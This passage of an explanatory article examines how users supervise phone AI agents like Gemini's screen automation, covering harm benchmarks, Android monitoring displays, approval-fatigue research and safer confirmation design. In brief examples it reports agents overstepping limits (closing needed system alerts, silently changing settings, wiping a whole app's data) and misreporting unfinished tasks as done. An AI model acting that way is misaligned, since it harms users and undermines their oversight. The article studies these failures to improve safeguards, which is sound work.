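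These are individual orders placed by experienced technology reporters, who were watching closely because they were writing about the feature. The orders show that it works on real phones with real accounts. Estimating an error rate would take hundreds of orders, and Google hasn't published one for screen automation.

The nine minutes Gemini takes to order dinner are no problem if the user is doing something else, but a user who has to watch the whole time would probably be quicker ordering by hand.

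### Mistakes that are hard to undo

A success rate counts all failures equally. An agent that gives up with an empty cart has wasted some time, but one that sends a private photo to the wrong person has done damage the user can't undo.

*CORA* (2026) introduces Phone-Harm, a benchmark of 150 harmful and 150 normal cases that measures this second kind of failure. Some of the harmful cases involve an attacker or a user with bad intentions. In others, the agent makes a mistake during an innocent task, such as picking the wrong recipient, changing a setting without mentioning it, or confirming something it shouldn't have. Labels on each step identify the exact tap on "Send", "Confirm" or "Allow" that did the harm.

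The normal cases test for false alarms. A safety check that blocked every payment would stop all the harmful ones, but it would also prevent the agent from paying a bill.

An earlier set of categories in *OS-Sentinel* (2025) includes irreversible actions, such as deleting files, and "over-automation", in which an agent completes a sensitive task without the user's awareness or approval. In one of its examples, an agent cleaning up a phone closes system alerts that the user needed to see.

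Measuring safety this way can make an incapable agent look safe. An agent that responds to a permission prompt by tapping an empty part of the screen does no harm, but only because it missed. *Safe, or Simply Incapable?* (2026) therefore classifies the next action at each risky moment as a safe choice, an unsafe choice, or a failure to do anything useful. Jin and colleagues found the same problem with planted text. If developers make a weak agent tap more accurately without improving its judgment, some of its misses will become harmful actions.

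How much harm a mistake does also depends on when the user finds out:

| Mistake | When the user could notice | Whether the user can undo it |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong quantity or missing item | In the cart, before paying | Easily, before the order goes through |
| Wrong delivery address | At the checkout, if the app shows the address | Sometimes, before the courier sets out |
| Message to the wrong person | When Gemini asks for confirmation, if it does | Rarely, once the person has read it |
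| Changed setting | Possibly weeks later | Usually, once the user has found it |
| Unfinished task that the agent reports as done | When the groceries don't arrive | By starting again, if there is still time |

A careful look at the checkout page can catch the first two. The others may leave no trace there.

### What Android shows the user

While Gemini operates an app, the user can watch the virtual display live and take control. The user can also end the task without opening the live view by tapping "Stop task" in the notification.

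If the user switches to another app, a notification chip stays at the top of the screen. Google says in its security post that the user can't dismiss the chip, so it is always clear when automation is running. But the chip looks no different when Gemini makes a mistake, such as adding the wrong milk.

The live view shows only the current screen. A user who opens it in the sixth minute of a dinner order can't see what Gemini chose in the second, and has to check the cart instead. For that, a record of past actions would be more useful, and here Android has less to offer. Google has announced or released several displays:

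| Display | What it shows | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Live view | The app as Gemini operates it | Available |
| Notification chip | That a task is running | Available |
| Agents page | Agents that can read information or act in apps | In the stable Android update of November 2026 |
| Assistant activity history | Which assistants were active in the past 24 hours, and in which apps | Promised "soon"; not out on 31 August |
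| Android Halo | Progress, questions and results in the status bar | Promised for later in 2026 |

The Agents page first appeared in a test version of Android 17. When Android Authority's *Android 17 QPR2 Beta 4 puts AI agents under supervision* (2026) described it on 31 August, the page was empty and prompted the user to install an agent. Its description suggests that it will also cover agents from other developers. Ordinary Pixel owners got the page in the stable update that began rolling out on 10 November, according to Mint's *Google rolls out Android 17 QPR2 for Pixel phones*. That update also added a log of the data that some on-device AI features use. Mint's list of changes doesn't mention the activity history or Halo.

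As described, the Agents page shows which agents have access, but not what they did with it. The activity history would also show which apps they used, but not what they did in each app. A user who found two deliveries of groceries at the door could confirm from the history that Gemini had used the grocery app that day, but not whether Gemini had tapped the button twice or the user had placed the second order themselves.

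Chrome keeps a somewhat better record. According to Google's desktop instructions for auto browse, Chrome's history marks the sites Gemini visited with a special icon, and the user can review the chats in their Gemini activity. Neither record shows what the agent clicked on those sites.

Halo is meant for questions as well as progress reports. Sharma (2026), in *Google shares more details about Android Halo and how it'll work*, reports that it will give agents a fixed place in the status bar where they can ask the user questions without taking over the screen. Google also plans an interface that will let other developers' agents use Halo, according to FutureFive's *Google previews Android Halo for AI agents on Android* (2026). Questions would be easier to find there than among ordinary notifications, but they would also be easier to answer with a quick tap in the middle of something else,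 which isn't necessarily good.

### Watching work that runs in the background

Google built screen automation to run in the background, yet it tells users that monitoring is "the most important way to protect against risk" and holds them responsible for the result. Google takes the same position on auto browse and adds that Chrome's safeguards "aren't intended to replace your monitoring".

Google can reasonably argue that screen automation is a beta feature and that promising no mistakes would be worse. It also asks users to watch especially closely when a task is important or a mistake could cause a problem, and not to use the feature in emergencies. Someone who follows this advice might let Gemini fill a grocery cart without watching and pay attention only at the checkout.

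But to follow the advice, users have to predict which tasks will go wrong. An ordinary grocery order becomes important when Gemini replaces the delivery address, and a user who thought the task was harmless won't be watching. The feature is also most useful to the people least able to watch it, such as someone who has an agent order a taxi because they are busy packing a suitcase.

Google holds the user responsible for Gemini's mistakes, but Google decides when Gemini stops to ask and how much it shows. The user can only watch, stop the task or choose not to use the feature. Google's warning states only its own position, so it doesn't determine whether a shop will take back 12 cartons of milk or whether a card company will refund the purchase.

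### How people treat requests for approval

Research on Android's permission screens gives some idea of how much attention users give routine requests. In 2012, Android listed an app's permissions before installation, and the user had to accept the whole list or do without the app. For *Android Permissions* (2012), Felt, Ha and colleagues surveyed 308 Android users online and observed 25 others in a laboratory. In both groups, only 17% paid attention to the permissions when installing an app. Among survey respondents, 3% correctly answered all three questions about what permissions meant.

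Those screens were long, technical and easy to skip, and Android has since replaced the riskiest parts with separate prompts that appear while the user is in the app. A confirmation that reads "Send this message to Anna?" is much easier to understand. The old result is a reason to avoid badly designed requests, but it doesn't predict how well every confirmation will work.

More recent figures come from programmers who use Anthropic's coding agent. They approve 93% of its permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Claude Code auto mode* (2026). In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic found that new users let the agent work without asking in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Experienced users seem to have moved from approving each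 step to intervening when something looked wrong.

This may be a sensible way to supervise a coding agent, because programmers can read a record of what it did and usually have tools that restore an earlier version of a file. A phone user with a half-finished taxi booking has no such record or tools.

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) reports a study of 248 people who used an agent for everyday tasks such as booking flights and paying by credit card. The agent proposed a plan, then carried it out step by step in a simulation. Involving people helped when the plan was good and they stepped in where necessary, but plans that merely sounded plausible easily misled them about how far to trust the agent. Chrome and Gemini also present plans at the start, and this finding is a reason not to treat a user's approval as proof that the plan is right.

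Of these studies, only the one from 2012 was about phones, and it involved no AI agents. The coding figures come from work on computers, and He and colleagues used a simulation. We can still only guess whether people are more careful with an agent on their phone, because it is spending their own money, or less careful, because they may be distracted, for example while riding a bus.

### Seven errors out of ten

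Suppose an agent carries out 100 tasks and makes a mistake in 10 of them. Five of the mistakes appear on a screen where the agent asks for confirmation, and the user notices three but accidentally approves the other two. The agent doesn't ask for confirmation on the remaining five, perhaps because it didn't recognize that those steps were risky. In total, seven of the 10 mistakes go through.

The numbers are invented, but they help separate the problem of where confirmations appear from the problem of how much attention the user pays. If the user paid perfect attention, five mistakes would still go through because the agent never asked the user to confirm them. If the developer moved the confirmations so that they covered eight mistakes, and the user's attention stayed the same, the user would catch about five and miss the other five. In this example, better placement stops about as many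 mistakes as perfect attention, and developers can change placement more easily than they can change users' attention.

The example also shows why a high approval rate doesn't prove people are careless. If each of the 100 tasks has one confirmation request, the user approves 97 requests, and 95 of those approvals are correct. The 93% that Anthropic reports could therefore come from careful programmers with a good agent or from careless ones with a bad agent. To tell the difference, a researcher would have to know how many of the requests the programmers should have refused.

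Asking for confirmation more often can make users less likely to catch mistakes. Suppose the agent now asks four times per task instead of once, and all 10 mistakes in 100 tasks reach a confirmation. The user faces 400 requests, of which 390 are fine, and soon starts tapping "yes" out of habit. If they now notice only three of the 10 mistakes, seven still go through, and the user has answered 300 extra requests with no benefit.

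### Fewer requests and cheaper mistakes

Agents may therefore protect people better by asking for confirmation rarely, at the step that commits the user, and showing the details that matter at that step. For a grocery order, a good confirmation would list the total, the delivery address and any items that differ from the request. "Gemini is ready to continue" gives the user nothing to check. Developers could use cases like those in Phone-Harm to test where they place confirmations, counting the harmful taps that a confirmation catches and the normal ones it interrupts.

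Some protections work without the user's attention. A spending limit enforced by the phone or the payment service would stop an order for 40 cartons of milk even while the user was asleep. Google's help page describes limits on how many requests a user can make per day, but none on how much money a task can spend. Paying with a prepaid card can partly make up for this. A spending limit would not catch small errors such as ordering the wrong kind of milk, which costs about the same as the right kind.

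Developers can also make mistakes easier to reverse. Gemini already does this when it leaves groceries in the cart for the user to check. An agent could also save a message as a draft, move deleted files to a bin, or prefer a taxi booking that the user can cancel for free. Aria UI wiped a whole recipe app when the user wanted to delete one recipe. That mistake would have been only a nuisance if Android had kept a copy of the app's data for a day.

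These measures have drawbacks too. A taxi fare may change while the agent waits for an answer, and groceries stay in the cart unordered if the user misses the notification. The case for the measures also rests more on reasoning than on trials with phone users. But they take only a few seconds of attention, while the user can still change the outcome, instead of nine minutes of constant watching during which usually nothing goes wrong.

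Watching the agent is still useful for actions that cannot be undone, such as sending a medical result to the wrong contact. For these tasks, it is safer to have the agent find the document and write the message, and to let the user choose the recipient and press "send".
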